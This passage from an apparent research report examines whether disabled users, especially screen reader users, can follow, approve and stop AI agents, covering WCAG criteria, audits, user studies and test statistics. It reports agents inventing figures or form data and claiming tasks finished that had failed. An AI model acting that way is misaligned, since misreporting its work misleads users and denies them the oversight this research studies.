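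The criterion also sets no limit on the number of key presses, so a page can still conform when Stop takes a long time to reach. Suppose the shop owner whose agent is emailing old prices has to press Tab 40 times to get past the links in the trace. At 0.75 seconds per press, reaching Stop takes 30 seconds, and an agent that sends an email every four seconds sends seven more in that time.

**No keyboard trap (2.1.2, level A).** Keyboard focus is the place on the page that receives the next key press. If focus can enter part of a page, the user must be able to move it out with the keyboard alone. Takeover could easily break this rule, because the user needs Tab and Escape to operate the website inside the remote browser, so neither key leads back to the agent's controls. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.2 No Keyboard Trap (Level A)* allows an unusual exit key if the page tells the user about it.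 Its example is a text editor in which Tab indents a line and Alt+F10 moves to the toolbar.

Escape is a risky key for stopping an agent because it also commonly closes dialogs, so a user who only wants to dismiss an approval prompt might end the whole task. Some screen readers also use Escape to leave their typing mode, so the first press may not reach the agent.

**Visible focus (2.4.7 and 2.4.11, level AA).** Sighted keyboard users need to see where the focus is. Criterion 2.4.7 requires a visible indicator, and 2.4.11, new in WCAG 2.2, prohibits other content from entirely hiding the focused element. Disability World's *WCAG 2.2* mentions chat widgets as one possible obstruction. An approval prompt that covers most of a focused Stop button would still pass 2.4.11 because part of the button remains visible.

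**Name and role (4.1.2, level A).** Software must be able to determine each control's name and what kind of control it is. A screen reader can then say "Stop agent, button". If the stop button is a square icon with no name, the user may hear only "button". W3C's *Name, Role, Value* also requires the page to notify assistive technology when these details change.

Two buttons both named "Stop" meet this criterion, even if one stops only the agent's web browsing. Criterion 2.4.6 requires labels to describe their purpose, but an auditor could reasonably decide that "Stop" describes the purpose of both buttons. An interface could therefore pass the audit even if its users stop the wrong thing.

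**Target size (2.5.8, level AA).** People with a hand tremor, or holding a phone on a bus, may miss a small button. The minimum size is "24 by 24 CSS pixels", a unit that doesn't depend on the screen's resolution. A smaller button passes if a circle 24 CSS pixels wide, centred on it, doesn't touch another target or another small target's circle. A small Stop icon with empty space around it can therefore pass. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.8* acknowledges that such targets can be hard to activate and suggests the stricter criterion 2.5.5 for important controls, which would include a stop button.

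### Time limits and consequential actions

Criterion 2.2.1 covers time limits that the page sets. If an approval prompt expires after 30 seconds, the user must generally be able to turn off, adjust or extend the limit. The rule is harder to apply to the time a user has to stop an agent's next action, because the agent continues without setting a deadline. An auditor who reads the criterion narrowly would pass an agent that sends an email every four seconds, even if a person using a switch device needs 20 seconds to reach Stop.

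Criterion 3.3.4 applies to pages that create legal commitments or financial transactions, or that "modify or delete user-controllable data". W3C's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* (2008) requires at least one of three safeguards: the user can reverse the submission, the page checks entries for errors and lets the user correct them, or the user can review, confirm and correct the information before finalizing the submission.

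An agent can bypass this protection even on a website that conforms. A shop may meet the criterion by showing a review page before payment, but if an agent reads that page and clicks "Place order", the user never sees it. The agent's own interface then has to provide the safeguard. A prompt that reads "Unsubscribe from 31 lists?" without naming the senders would be a weak safeguard.

### What "Pause, Stop, Hide" covers

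Criterion 2.2.2, "Pause, Stop, Hide", covers "moving, blinking, scrolling, or auto-updating information", such as an animated advertisement or a stock ticker, which can distract people or make a page hard to read. The user must be able to pause, stop or hide this information. If it updates automatically, letting the user control how often it updates is also enough. Despite its title, the criterion does not require a stop button for an agent.

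A button that freezes the trace would satisfy this criterion even if the agent went on deleting files. It could also mislead users, who would reasonably think the agent had paused when they pressed "Pause" and saw the trace stop. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.2 Pause, Stop, Hide (Level A)* adds that a page need not keep streamed content that arrives during a pause, so the steps the agent took during that time could be missing when the display resumes.

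The criterion covers only content that starts automatically, which W3C contrasts with content that the user deliberately starts, for example by pressing a button. A trace that begins when the user presses Send arguably falls outside it. The criterion is more likely to apply if a scheduled task starts by itself while the user is reading something else on the page.

### How a screen reader handles streamed text

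A screen reader works from a structured description of the page that the browser supplies. When text changes somewhere other than the item being read, the screen reader announces the change only if the text is in a live region, a part of the page marked for such announcements. The browser reports the change to the screen reader, which controls when the user hears it.

W3C's techniques use a "status" region for the result of an action, a "log" for a sequence of updates and an "alert" for errors. Status and log updates are "polite", meaning that a screen reader waits for a break in its speech before announcing them, while alerts are "assertive" and interrupt. A progress bar may not be enough by itself, because support varies between browsers and assistive technologies, according to Government Digital Service's *4.1.3 Status Messages (AA)*.

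Language models produce text a few characters or words at a time, and many interfaces display each piece as it arrives. If the whole reply is in a live region, every piece is a change to announce, and several things can go wrong:

- If the designer has set the region to be read as a whole, the user may hear "I have", "I have archived", "I have archived 412".
- If the screen reader speaks only the additions, it may split words or read them without context.
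- If the announcements are assertive, each piece may cut off the one before, so the user hears a string of beginnings.
- If they are polite, speech can fall behind the agent. With 300 words waiting and a voice that reads 300 words a minute, "Stopped" comes a minute late.

A screen reader may also miss a message entirely if the page inserts a live region together with its first message, according to the accessibility site a11ybot. The designer should put an empty region on the page when it loads and add text later. A safer design for an agent keeps the streamed reply out of the live region, announces short messages about the agent's state, and lets the user choose when to read the full text.

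Criterion 4.1.3 (level AA) requires status messages to be available to assistive technology "without receiving focus". W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* classifies "18 results returned" as a status message, but not the list of results. By the same reasoning, "3 of 40 emails sent" is a status message and the agent's long explanation probably isn't. The boundary is debatable. In a W3C mailing-list discussion about whether a hint counts as a status message, Lauke (2026) rejected a "tight/lawyerly" reading and said the criterion was meant for messages that sighted people notice and screen reader users may miss.

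The criterion requires designers to make the messages they display available to assistive technology, but not to create new ones. An agent that stops without showing any confirmation can therefore conform. If the screen shows "Working" and the word then disappears, sighted users can infer that the work has ended, while a screen reader user hears nothing. W3C says the page should provide an equivalent message in that case, which can be hidden visually. It also warns that if the code marks only a number as changed, users may hear "three" without learning what the number refers to.

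Changing the Send button into a Stop button also creates problems. If the page deletes one button and inserts another, keyboard focus may return to the top of the page, and the user has to find the stop control from there. If the page keeps the button and changes its name, focus stays on the button, but a screen reader may not announce the new name. A user who presses Enter again to make sure the request was sent would then stop the agent. Keeping two separate buttons avoids both problems.

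Designers also have to choose whether an approval prompt takes the focus. A dialog that does gets the user's attention, and 4.1.3 doesn't apply because the screen reader announces the move. But if the focus lands on "Confirm" while somebody is typing, the next press of the space bar could approve the action. Starting the focus on the description of the action instead of a button reduces that risk.

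### The same run before and after repair

Suppose a shop owner uses a screen reader with an invented agent interface. In the first version, the Send button disappears when pressed, the reply streams into a live region, and the stop control is an unnamed icon. The second version has a separate Stop button next to Send and a short status region that is on the page from the start. The exact words announced would vary between screen readers.

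| Event | Before: the owner hears | After: the owner hears |
|---|---|---|
| The owner presses Send | Nothing, and the focus returns to the top of the page | "Agent working. Stop agent is the next button." |
| The reply appears on screen | "I'll", "I'll send", "I'll send the new" | Nothing; the text is under a heading, ready to read |
| The first email goes out | "One" | "1 of 40 sent. Attached: last year's prices." |
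| The owner looks for the stop control | "Home, link", "Inbox, link", and eventually "button" | "Stop agent, button" |
| The owner presses it | Nothing, as "Working" vanishes from the screen | "Stopping", then "Stopped. 3 of 40 emails sent, none waiting." |

An auditor would certainly fail the unnamed icon. The bare "One" and the silence at the end are problems under WCAG 4.1.3. The stuttering reply is harder to fail because the relevant entry in W3C's list of failures, on assertive announcements of unimportant content, still has no page explaining it.

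The repair also lets the owner notice the mistake after one email, because "Attached: last year's prices" reveals it and "One" does not. However, 40 such announcements would soon become tiresome. W3C warns against making a page too "chatty" and recommends user testing to find the right amount. The agent might announce the first email, then every tenth, and any problem immediately.

### An audit during a live run

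The stop control, the trace and the approval prompts may appear only while the agent works, so the auditor has to repeat each check during a run.

| Check | On the idle page | During a run |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scan | Look for unnamed controls and poor contrast | Scan again while the agent is planning, working, waiting for approval and stopped |
| Keyboard only | Reach every control and see where the focus is | Stop the agent from the text box, the trace and a takeover; count key presses and seconds |
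| Two screen readers | Listen to the name and role of each control | Record every announcement and compare it with the event log |
| 400% zoom | Check that nothing disappears or needs sideways scrolling | Check that Stop and new prompts stay within reach as the trace grows |
| Voice control | Activate each button by saying its visible label | Say "Click Stop" while the agent works, including when two Stop buttons are visible |
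| Reduced motion | Check that unnecessary animation ends | Check that words still show whether the agent is working |

Two common combinations are NVDA with Chrome on Windows and VoiceOver with Safari on a Mac. Replaying a recorded run gives both screen readers the same events, so differences between them come from the software, not the agent. The stop tests still need a live agent. The auditor should note the version of each program, since an update to any of them can change what users hear.

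If the screen reader's speech and the agent's events are timestamped with the same clock, the auditor can report how many messages the screen reader repeated, delayed or never spoke, and how long after the agent's last action the screen reader said "Stopped". The user experiences this delay as additional stop latency. If the screen reader says "Stopped" before the agent's last action, the message is false, even if it is accessible.

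Zooming in can hide a control. At 400%, a window 1,280 pixels wide fits only 320 CSS pixels of content across, so a side panel containing the Stop control may collapse into a menu. Deque University's *4.1.3 Status Changes (AA)* notes that people who use screen magnifiers can also miss messages that appear outside the enlarged area. To test for this, the auditor should trigger an approval prompt while viewing the far end of the trace.

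Voice control relies on the names of controls in the code, so if a button is labelled "Stop" but named "Cancel generation", saying "Click Stop" may do nothing. If an icon has no label, users have to guess its name or ask the software to number everything on the screen. The reduced-motion check catches missing signs of activity rather than distracting ones. If a spinning icon is the only sign that the agent is working, users may see no sign at all once the animation is off.

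An auditor should also try to take over from the agent by each method. If the remote browser reaches the user as video, a screen reader can't read the text or buttons inside it, so a screen reader user can't use the browser even after pressing a perfectly labelled "Take over" button.

### What automated checks miss

WCAG and automated tools both miss some accessibility barriers. *TaskAudit* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which users encountered 36 types of accessibility problem, 22 of which WCAG 2.1 covered. It also cites an analysis in which automated checkers detected 17% to 31% of the errors experts had identified.

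The missing problems can be the serious ones. For *Bridging the Gap between Automated Intervention and Actual User Experience* (2026), Huq, He and colleagues reviewed 31 papers about tools that find or fix accessibility problems in mobile apps. They then watched 13 blind testers use four Android apps, for budgeting, habits, flash cards and an encyclopedia, in 20 sessions. The testers explored each app freely, then worked through set tasks, thinking aloud. The researchers gave hints only as a last resort.

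The last column below combines cases in which a tester was blocked, found a control unusable, or needed help or misunderstood a function badly enough to be obstructed.

| Kind of problem | Times a tester met it | Share with one of these severe effects |
|---|---|---|
| A change shown only visually | 11 | 100% |
| A control that can't be activated properly | 30 | 77% |
| Missing feedback or instructions | 37 | 30% |
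| Difficult navigation | 89 | 24% |
| Missing label | 35 | 17% |
| Wrong or unclear label | 81 | 15% |

The reviewed tools addressed missing labels more often than any other problem, but missing labels never completely blocked a tester. This was partly because the phone's screen reader could guess some labels from the icons. Missing feedback was not a category in the 31 papers. When a button opened a menu without an announcement, one tester said, "it was just dead silence". Somebody who stops an agent and hears nothing would be in the same position, but with more at stake.

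These were ordinary apps. The researchers chose them for their accessibility problems and added more faults to some, so the counts don't show how common each problem is. The results still show that passing a scan for missing labels is poor evidence that a blind person can use a control.

TaskAudit looks for problems that appear only when someone uses an app. One part examines a screenshot and writes a task for each control it recognises. Agents based on GPT-4o then attempt the tasks through Android's screen reader, receiving its words but no picture of the screen. A third part reads the record of these attempts and decides whether a failure came from the app or the agent.

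To evaluate it, three researchers tried 475 interactions on 54 screens from 14 apps, by touch and with the screen reader. They found 78 errors that at least two of them had noted.

| Tool | Errors found, out of 78 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility Scanner | 4 | Not calculated |
| ScreenAudit | 10 | Not calculated |
| Groundhog | 20 | 118 |
| TaskAudit | 48 | 23 |

The comparison favours TaskAudit somewhat, because the other tools weren't designed to find all these errors. Groundhog looks only for controls that a screen reader can't reach or activate, which accounted for 37 of the 78 errors, and it found nine that TaskAudit missed. About a third of TaskAudit's reports were false alarms, so a person still has to check them. Checking each screen took about 19 minutes and cost $0.61.

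The published breakdown implies that TaskAudit found 7 of the 11 feedback errors, such as a menu that opened silently, so the approach is promising for finding stop controls that give no confirmation. But it missed 30 errors in total, 21 of them because it never created a task for the faulty control. It could easily miss a Stop button for the same reason if the button isn't in the initial screenshot. TaskAudit also restores a saved copy of the phone before each task. Restoring the phone can't reset an agent that runs on a company's servers, so a team would have to build a separate set-up with a live run.

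Even then, success would not mean that a person could stop the agent in time. TaskAudit's agents may swipe through as many as 60 items to find a control. Some existing tools flag anything that takes more than 15 swipes, but Huq, He and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't establish whether users have a problem. For a stop control, instead of using a fixed limit, the auditor can measure how long screen reader users take to make those swipes and compare that time with the intervention window.

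## What studies with disabled users show

An audit can show that a screen reader user is able to reach a stop control, but finding out whether they know when to use it takes a study with people. The most useful evidence comes from blind people, who can use agents to get past barriers in other software but often find the agents' own work hard to follow.

### Getting past barriers in other software

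Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, first gave four blind or low-vision people who had never used a browser agent one to use for their everyday web tasks for a week. In a follow-up comparison, the participants completed 40% of tasks with the agent, taking 42 seconds per task, and 25% with a screen reader alone, taking 217 seconds. Each person had six tasks, so if everyone tried all of them both ways, they completed only about four more tasks in total with the agent.

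A larger comparison was less favourable to agents. For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight blind or low-vision people and eight sighted people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows computers, such as making a chart in Excel. The recordings last 40.4 hours and contain 158,325 events, such as key presses and mouse clicks. The researchers then gave the same tasks to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

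| Who did the tasks | Success rate | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted participants | 99% | 92 seconds |
| Blind and low-vision participants | About 85% | 211 seconds |
| Agent with keyboard and mouse | 78.3% | 325 seconds |
| Agent with keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 seconds |
| Agent with a magnified view | 28.3% | 1,072 seconds |

Even at its best, this agent was slower than the blind and low-vision participants and completed slightly fewer tasks. The two studies used different tasks and agents, and both agents are several generations old, so neither result shows how much time a current product would save. An agent could still help with some tasks, such as recording part of the screen. All eight sighted participants did this by dragging the mouse, but all eight blind or low-vision participants failed because they didn't know the complex shortcuts they needed.

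Screen reader users find it hard to follow an agent that points and clicks. The keyboard-only condition imitated one part of screen reader use by taking away the agent's mouse. This nearly halved the agent's success rate and didn't make it behave like a person. After an error, participants usually corrected the last step and carried on, whereas the agent often repeated a long sequence or started again. The agent had a view of the whole screen but couldn't use the screen reader's announcements. Restricting an agent to the keyboard doesn't make its work easier to follow, so it needs to report to its user what it is doing.

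The blind participants also waited for the screen reader to finish speaking and often repeated an action to confirm that it had worked. This makes a Send button that turns into a Stop button especially risky for them.

### Following an agent by ear

GitHub Copilot is an AI coding assistant with an Agent mode that searches a project, edits files and runs commands by itself. In *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied how 16 screen reader users, 13 of them blind and three with low vision, worked with Copilot. They presented the study at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, as *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2026).

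Participants first joined a remote session of about two hours, in which they followed a tutorial, spent about an hour on a programming task and gave their first impressions. They then used Copilot in their own programming for two weeks and kept a diary. Fifteen returned for a half-hour interview.

Each participant had one of four tasks: writing part of a chat server, writing part of a chat client, analysing a data file for a report, or fixing a faulty calculator program. The researchers had made the tasks too hard for a model to solve in one attempt. Only one participant met every requirement, and four met none. Sighted engineers had finished three of the tasks, and fixed most of the calculator's faults, in 20 to 40 minutes. But these engineers were professionals with more than five years' experience, so the difference can't be attributed to the screen reader alone.

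While Agent mode was working, participants repeatedly heard "Working" and "Progress", along with sound effects. When Copilot needed permission to run a command, it announced "Action required: Run command in terminal" and then went back to "Progress", which made it unclear that the agent was waiting for the user. One participant asked whether he was supposed to run the command, and what the command was. Even when live regions deliver both messages correctly, a user may keep waiting without realizing that the agent needs their permission, or may approve a command without knowing what it does.

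More announcements would not necessarily have helped. One participant tried to read the part of the reply that had already arrived, but repeated announcements of "Progress" interrupted him, and he had to listen to the same sentence again. Another had switched to other work and wanted announcements from Copilot only when he needed to act. Chen and colleagues suggest a shortcut for checking the agent's current status and a "do not disturb" mode that announces only requests for the user's input.

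Participants also had to combine information from the chat panel, the code editor and the terminal (a text window where commands run and errors appear). In one session, the chat panel indicated that the agent had succeeded while the terminal showed an error. The participant noticed the error only after the interviewer pointed it out. Two others asked Copilot to put results from the terminal into a report, and it inserted invented figures instead. They, too, needed a reminder to check, which they would not have had when working alone.

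Even chatbots that only write replies differ in the information they give screen reader users. In *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users*, Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna (2025) and two other experts inspected four such chatbots. Three of the five evaluators were blind and used JAWS, a screen reader for Windows. The tasks were to write a prompt, read the reply and ask for clarification, and copy a reply for use elsewhere.

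| Chatbot | Announced while it writes | What happens when the reply is ready |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "ChatGPT is generating a response" | The screen reader reads the reply |
| Microsoft Copilot | Nothing | The screen reader reads the reply |
| Gemini | "Gemini is typing" | It announces "Gemini has responded", and the user has to find the reply |
| Perplexity | "Pending", but not consistently | The user has to find the reply |

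All four chatbots scored above 90% in Lighthouse, an automated accessibility checker. Yet returning to a reply took many key presses in every one, and none of their copy buttons identified which reply it would copy. The study inspected 2025 interfaces rather than testing them with ordinary users, and the products may have changed since. The silence that merely annoys users while a chatbot writes could do serious harm while an agent is deleting files.

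Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026), in *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, observed one low-vision engineer using Perplexity's Comet browser by voice. During a long delay, Comet gave no audible sign that it was working. He realised it was still working because he could just make out a coloured animation and knew such systems can be slow. A blind user would have missed the animation, and a less technical user might have assumed the browser had failed. Comet also filled in a form with invented data without asking him.

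### Focus, reviewing changes and what helped

In the Copilot study, participants often lost track of the keyboard focus. One accidentally moved it out of the chat box and typed her request into an open file. Ctrl+Enter accepted a code change in the chat panel but opened a list of suggestions in the editor, so someone who wanted suggestions and wrongly thought the focus was in the editor could accept a change they hadn't reviewed.

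Participants spent longer reviewing Copilot's work than on any other activity, nearly 12 of the 38 minutes that went to programming activities themselves. The comparison view mixed unchanged, deleted and added lines, so one participant had to remember what he had just heard to work out what had changed. Another lost track of how many changes he had yet to review. When Agent mode corrected its own work several times, the results all appeared in one long block without headings to jump between.

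Copilot had an undo button, but the tutorial didn't mention it, and many participants later asked whether one existed. The button was attached to the user's own message, which one participant said he rarely revisited. He had instead asked Copilot in ordinary language to undo the change, and said this "seemed to work". A tester would have to compare the files to find out whether the change had been undone.

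Several features did help. Participants liked the keyboard shortcuts, including one that both opened and closed the chat panel. Sound cues marked changes in the code without adding more speech, and a continuous sound during a reply let one participant do other work until the reply ended. Many also liked the accessible view, which shows a reply as plain text readable with the arrow keys. Opening it put the focus at the top, and closing it returned the focus to the text box. However, the view sometimes left out which files had changed, and users had to refresh it by hand to get new text.

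No feature suited everyone. Some participants mixed up the sounds, although one who had trouble at first came to value them. Automatic reading worked well for short replies but made long ones hard to follow. Tests should therefore let participants turn these aids on and off, as they would at home.

Agent mode was the most popular during the first session, but after two weeks, 12 of the 15 remaining participants often used Ask mode, which requires confirmation before it changes a file, and 10 often used Agent mode. Chen and colleagues see the shift as a growing wish for control. Participants also found Copilot valuable for work that had previously been difficult or impossible. One back-end developer could now build visual interfaces without the exhausting work of calculating where each element should go. He still asked a sighted colleague to check the result because he could not judge the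 layout alone.

### Tasks that only seem complete

In their field study, Peng and colleagues recorded 576 requests that the browser agent could in principle have carried out. The agent reported completing 484 of them, but the researchers judged that it had completed only 189 of those correctly.

| Why the other 295 were wrong | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent made a clear mistake, such as choosing the "cheapest" item without sorting by price | 113 |
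| The request left out something important, such as a travel date | 107 |
| Several options fitted the request, and the agent chose one without asking | 75 |

This is a strict standard, because an agent that bought one of several equally cheap bottles of water would be marked wrong. But according to the interviews, participants had been unaware of the alternatives in 95% of the cases where the agent acted without clarifying what they wanted. They also said that the agent's written history seldom showed accurately whether a task had succeeded or failed, and several failed tasks had seemed complete.

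A longer study with a newer model also found many unfinished tasks. For *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues built an agent interface that works with screen readers, and eight blind people used it on their own computers for three weeks. GPT-5 fully completed 52.5% of their 1,258 commands and partially completed another 34%. It once wrongly reported that Word had no setting for custom margins. Another time, it prepared to export a file as a PDF but never clicked Save. In Excel, it created a new sheet, did not detect that it had finished, and created several more.

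Participants sometimes avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped trying kinds of task that had failed before, so the success rate covers only tasks they were willing to hand over. They wanted to approve, change or stop important actions, and one said, "I do not want it making decisions on its own." Kodandaram and colleagues graded the agent's work themselves, so their results don't show how often participants noticed its mistakes.

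### Pausing for the user's choice

Peng and colleagues designed their own agent, Morae, to pause when the user has a choice to make. At each step, a language model checks whether several options fit the request or whether the request leaves something out. If so, Morae collects the details needed for an informed choice, pauses, and presents the options as labelled form controls. Otherwise, it carries on. Morae plays different sounds for clicking, typing, asking a question and finishing an action. Users can also ask a second model to check the result.

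The researchers first tested the pauses without participants, running 256 tasks three times each. Half of the tasks required a pause. They compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator and several simpler versions of Morae.

| Measure | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success when a pause was required | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success when no pause was required | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Share of required pauses it made | 69.8% | 59.1% |
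| Share of its pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |

Morae was better than Operator at giving users a choice but worse at tasks that didn't need one. Its overall success rate was 55.2% to Operator's 53.1%, but that lead depends on the even split between the two kinds of task. In the field study, only about 32% of feasible requests needed a choice that the agent hadn't offered. With that mix, the same success rates on each kind of task would put Operator slightly ahead, at about 54% to 51%. A team might still prefer Morae if avoiding a wrong choice for the user matters more than finishing an extra task.

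Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent Morae is based on. They did nine tasks with each agent on a shopping website, Google Calendar and Google Docs. The order varied between participants.

| Average result | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.92 | 2.98 | 4.03 |
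| Time | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Awareness of results, rated 1 to 7 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Confidence in using the agent, rated 1 to 7 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

Participants spent most of the extra time making choices, so a faster agent would not have served them better. Operator showed its remote browser as a stream of images, which participants couldn't inspect with their own screen readers, so they had to trust Operator's account of what it had done.

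The high ratings for Morae call for some caution. Participants completed only 61% of the tasks with it but rated their awareness of its results 6.4 out of 7. The researchers didn't report asking them which tasks had failed, so, as with the SUS, some high ratings may have come from people who missed a failure. The tasks also came from the set used in the technical test, which included many choices of the kind Morae was designed to detect. One participant was happy to let the agent continue without pausing but thought others would want more pauses, and suggested letting each user decide.

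### Testing whether agents explain their steps

An agent could also help its user by explaining each step as it happens. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, August 2026) introduced a benchmark for this, with 225 tasks across 16 interfaces. In one task, the agent must prepare a payment, explain what it is doing, and stop for approval before pressing the final button. An automatic scorer checks whether each explanation matches the action and the page, and whether it connects the action to the user's goal.

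Three Gemini models attempted 25 of the tasks. They received a text description of each page but no screenshot.

| Model | Tasks completed | Explanation score, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 | 0.74 |

The newest model gave better explanations than its predecessor but completed only one more task. The benchmark accepts only one route through each task, so some failures may have been reasonable alternatives. No disabled people took part, and a high score would not show that anyone could understand the explanations at the speed they arrived or use them to catch a mistake. A team could use the benchmark to find agents that describe actions they haven't taken, then test the better agents with screen reader users.

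### Groups with little evidence

Few participants in this research had low vision. The Copilot study had three, the Comet study had one, and Kodandaram and colleagues included none. People who magnify the screen need separate studies.

The nearest evidence on people with motor disabilities comes from studies of facial-gesture input and robot control. *AdaptaFace* (2026) tested a system that helps people swipe, click and zoom with facial gestures. Its 16 participants had motor impairments, but they controlled an interface directly rather than supervising an agent. In *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025), wheelchair users shared control of a robot for tasks such as taking clothes off a drying rack. One participant commented that "it did what it wanted", and users of software agents might have the same complaint. Neither study shows whether someone who uses a switch or facial gestures can stop a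 software agent in time.

Some research on technology for disabled people leaves them out of the hands-on tests. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, 2025) surveyed people with severe motor disabilities, their families, friends and medical professionals about a robot controlled by eye movements, but the people who then operated the robot had no motor impairments. Such a test can reveal technical faults, but not how tiring the controls are for the intended users.

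*ElderBench* (2026) tested agents on 249 smartphone requests supplied by older adults and found that current agents had substantial trouble carrying them out. It did not test whether older adults could notice and correct the agents' mistakes.

None of the agent studies described here set out to recruit people with cognitive, hearing or speech disabilities, though other studies may have. Results from screen reader users don't show whether people with these disabilities can stop, read and correct an agent. A deaf user can't hear the sounds that helped blind programmers. Software may not recognise a spoken stop command from someone with a speech disability, and a person with a memory impairment may lose track of a long plan or a prompt that disappears.

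### How to test with disabled participants

Participants should use their own equipment and settings where possible. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues had blind participants operate the researchers' laptops remotely, which protected their private data and gave everyone the same files. Participants could adjust the screen reader first, but some braille display settings and personal shortcuts didn't transfer. Two of the eight tried shortcuts that no longer worked and had to take extra steps. For an agent test, a reasonable compromise is to create test accounts that participants open on their own computers. If the study records the screen, participants should know exactly what it captures and be able to stop the recording.

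Participants also need time to learn the product before the measured tasks begin. Screen reader users often can't rely on the usual tutorials. One participant in the Copilot study had found no recommendations for the coding tool Cursor that explained how to use it with a screen reader. In *Accessible AI agent*, a post to a discussion list for the NVDA screen reader, Shah (2026) asked which agents were both capable and usable. Another user replied that a brief attempt with Google's Antigravity had been discouraging. The practice session should cover the basic commands without revealing the control under test. If the Copilot tutorial had pointed out the undo button, the researchers might never have learned that people couldn't find it.

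Participants who think aloud may talk over the screen reader and miss the word "Stopped", and the researcher could then wrongly blame the interface. Participants can instead work silently during the timed part, then listen to a recording of the few minutes around the error and explain what they were thinking. The recording needs to include the screen reader's speech as well as the picture, preferably with the speech on a separate track from the participant's voice.

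The researcher must also ensure that a seeded error produces a sign the participant can perceive. If the only sign is a changed screenshot, a blind participant gets no cue to intervene. The researcher should report this as an interface fault, not as a slow reaction.

Individual results matter because people use the same assistive technology very differently. In one web task recorded by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, a blind participant took 237 seconds to make 64 actions, while another took 77 seconds to make 77, so an average would describe neither. Long sessions can tire people, so the researchers let participants spread the 60 tasks over several visits.

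Pay should cover all the time participants give, including installation, practice and diary entries. Paying per task would give less per hour to people whose equipment makes the work slower. Peng and colleagues paid $100 an hour for the evaluation of Morae, and Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues paid $30. In the Copilot study, participants received $70 for about two and a half hours of sessions and two weeks of diary-keeping, plus $10 for a subscription.

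Facilitators must not supply information that the interface leaves out. In the Copilot study, the interviewer told participants the agent's status whenever they asked, to keep the session moving. One participant replied, "You are my accessibility feature." In a test of whether people can control an agent, the facilitator should write down the question and ask what the participant would do alone. If the participant is still stuck after a preset time, the facilitator can help, but the task then counts as assisted.

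## Deciding whether an interface passes

Small, repeated tests of the kind Nielsen recommends are meant to find problems, so a team can change the tasks between sessions, give hints and use a half-finished design. The consultancy Research Collective reports that the term for this in US medical-device guidance is formative evaluation, which is meant to explore an interface's strengths, weaknesses and unexpected use errors.

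To support a claim that the product is adequate, the team needs a different test, usually called a summative or validation test. The team writes down what counts as passing, then tests the final version without helping participants. If nobody fails, the team also has to work out how many failures it could have missed.

### Writing a pass criterion

"Users can easily stop the agent" is not a usable criterion, because almost any result would satisfy it. A usable one specifies six things.

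| Part | Example for the inbox agent |
|---|---|
| User group | Adults who use a screen reader daily and have never used this agent |
| Task | Have the agent archive newsletters while answering customers' questions in another window |
| Fault | Ten minutes into the run, the agent starts archiving a shop's invoices |
| Time limit | The agent makes its last change within 60 seconds of the first perceptible sign of the fault |
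| Required success rate | More than 95% of such users |
| Confidence | 95% |

The time limit depends on the harm. A minute of wrong archiving is easy to reverse, but if the agent were deleting the only copies of files, the limit would have to be the intervention window. The team also has to define failure, and in this example participants fail if they need help, never stop the agent, or stop only its web browsing.

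Probably few interfaces would reach 95% if participants had to notice the fault unprompted. Few of Anthropic's testers refused the planted dangerous command, even though a prompt asked them about it. A team should therefore set separate criteria for noticing a fault and for stopping the agent when asked to. If many participants miss the fault, the team would have to slow the agent down, make its actions reversible or block the dangerous ones.

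### What a test with no failures can rule out

Let p be the share of users who would fail. The chance that n independently chosen participants all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a test without failures leaves open at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 15 participants, p is about 18%, which means that if 18% of all users would fail, all 15 participants would still succeed about one time in twenty.

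| Participants, none of whom fail | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of participants gives nearly the same answers for the larger samples.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good interfaces. If only 1% of users would fail, 59 participants would all succeed just 55% of the time. A team that tests 93 people and allows one failure can also rule out a 5% failure rate, and the good interface passes 76% of the time. The team has to choose the rule before the sessions, because a bad interface is more likely to pass if the team can keep adding participants after a failure until the result is a pass.

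Fifteen people who each do four runs don't count as 60 participants, because someone who can't find the button in one run will probably struggle in the next. The result also applies only to people like those the team recruited, and only to the fault and task it tested.

To rule out a 1% chance that the agent ignores a valid stop command, a script can start and stop it 299 times under varied conditions. This takes far less time than recruiting 299 people to look for the stop button.

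### Why each user group needs its own result

Suppose 90 sighted mouse users and 10 screen reader users take a test. All the mouse users stop the agent, but five of the screen reader users don't. The overall success rate is 95%, although the interface failed half of the screen reader users.

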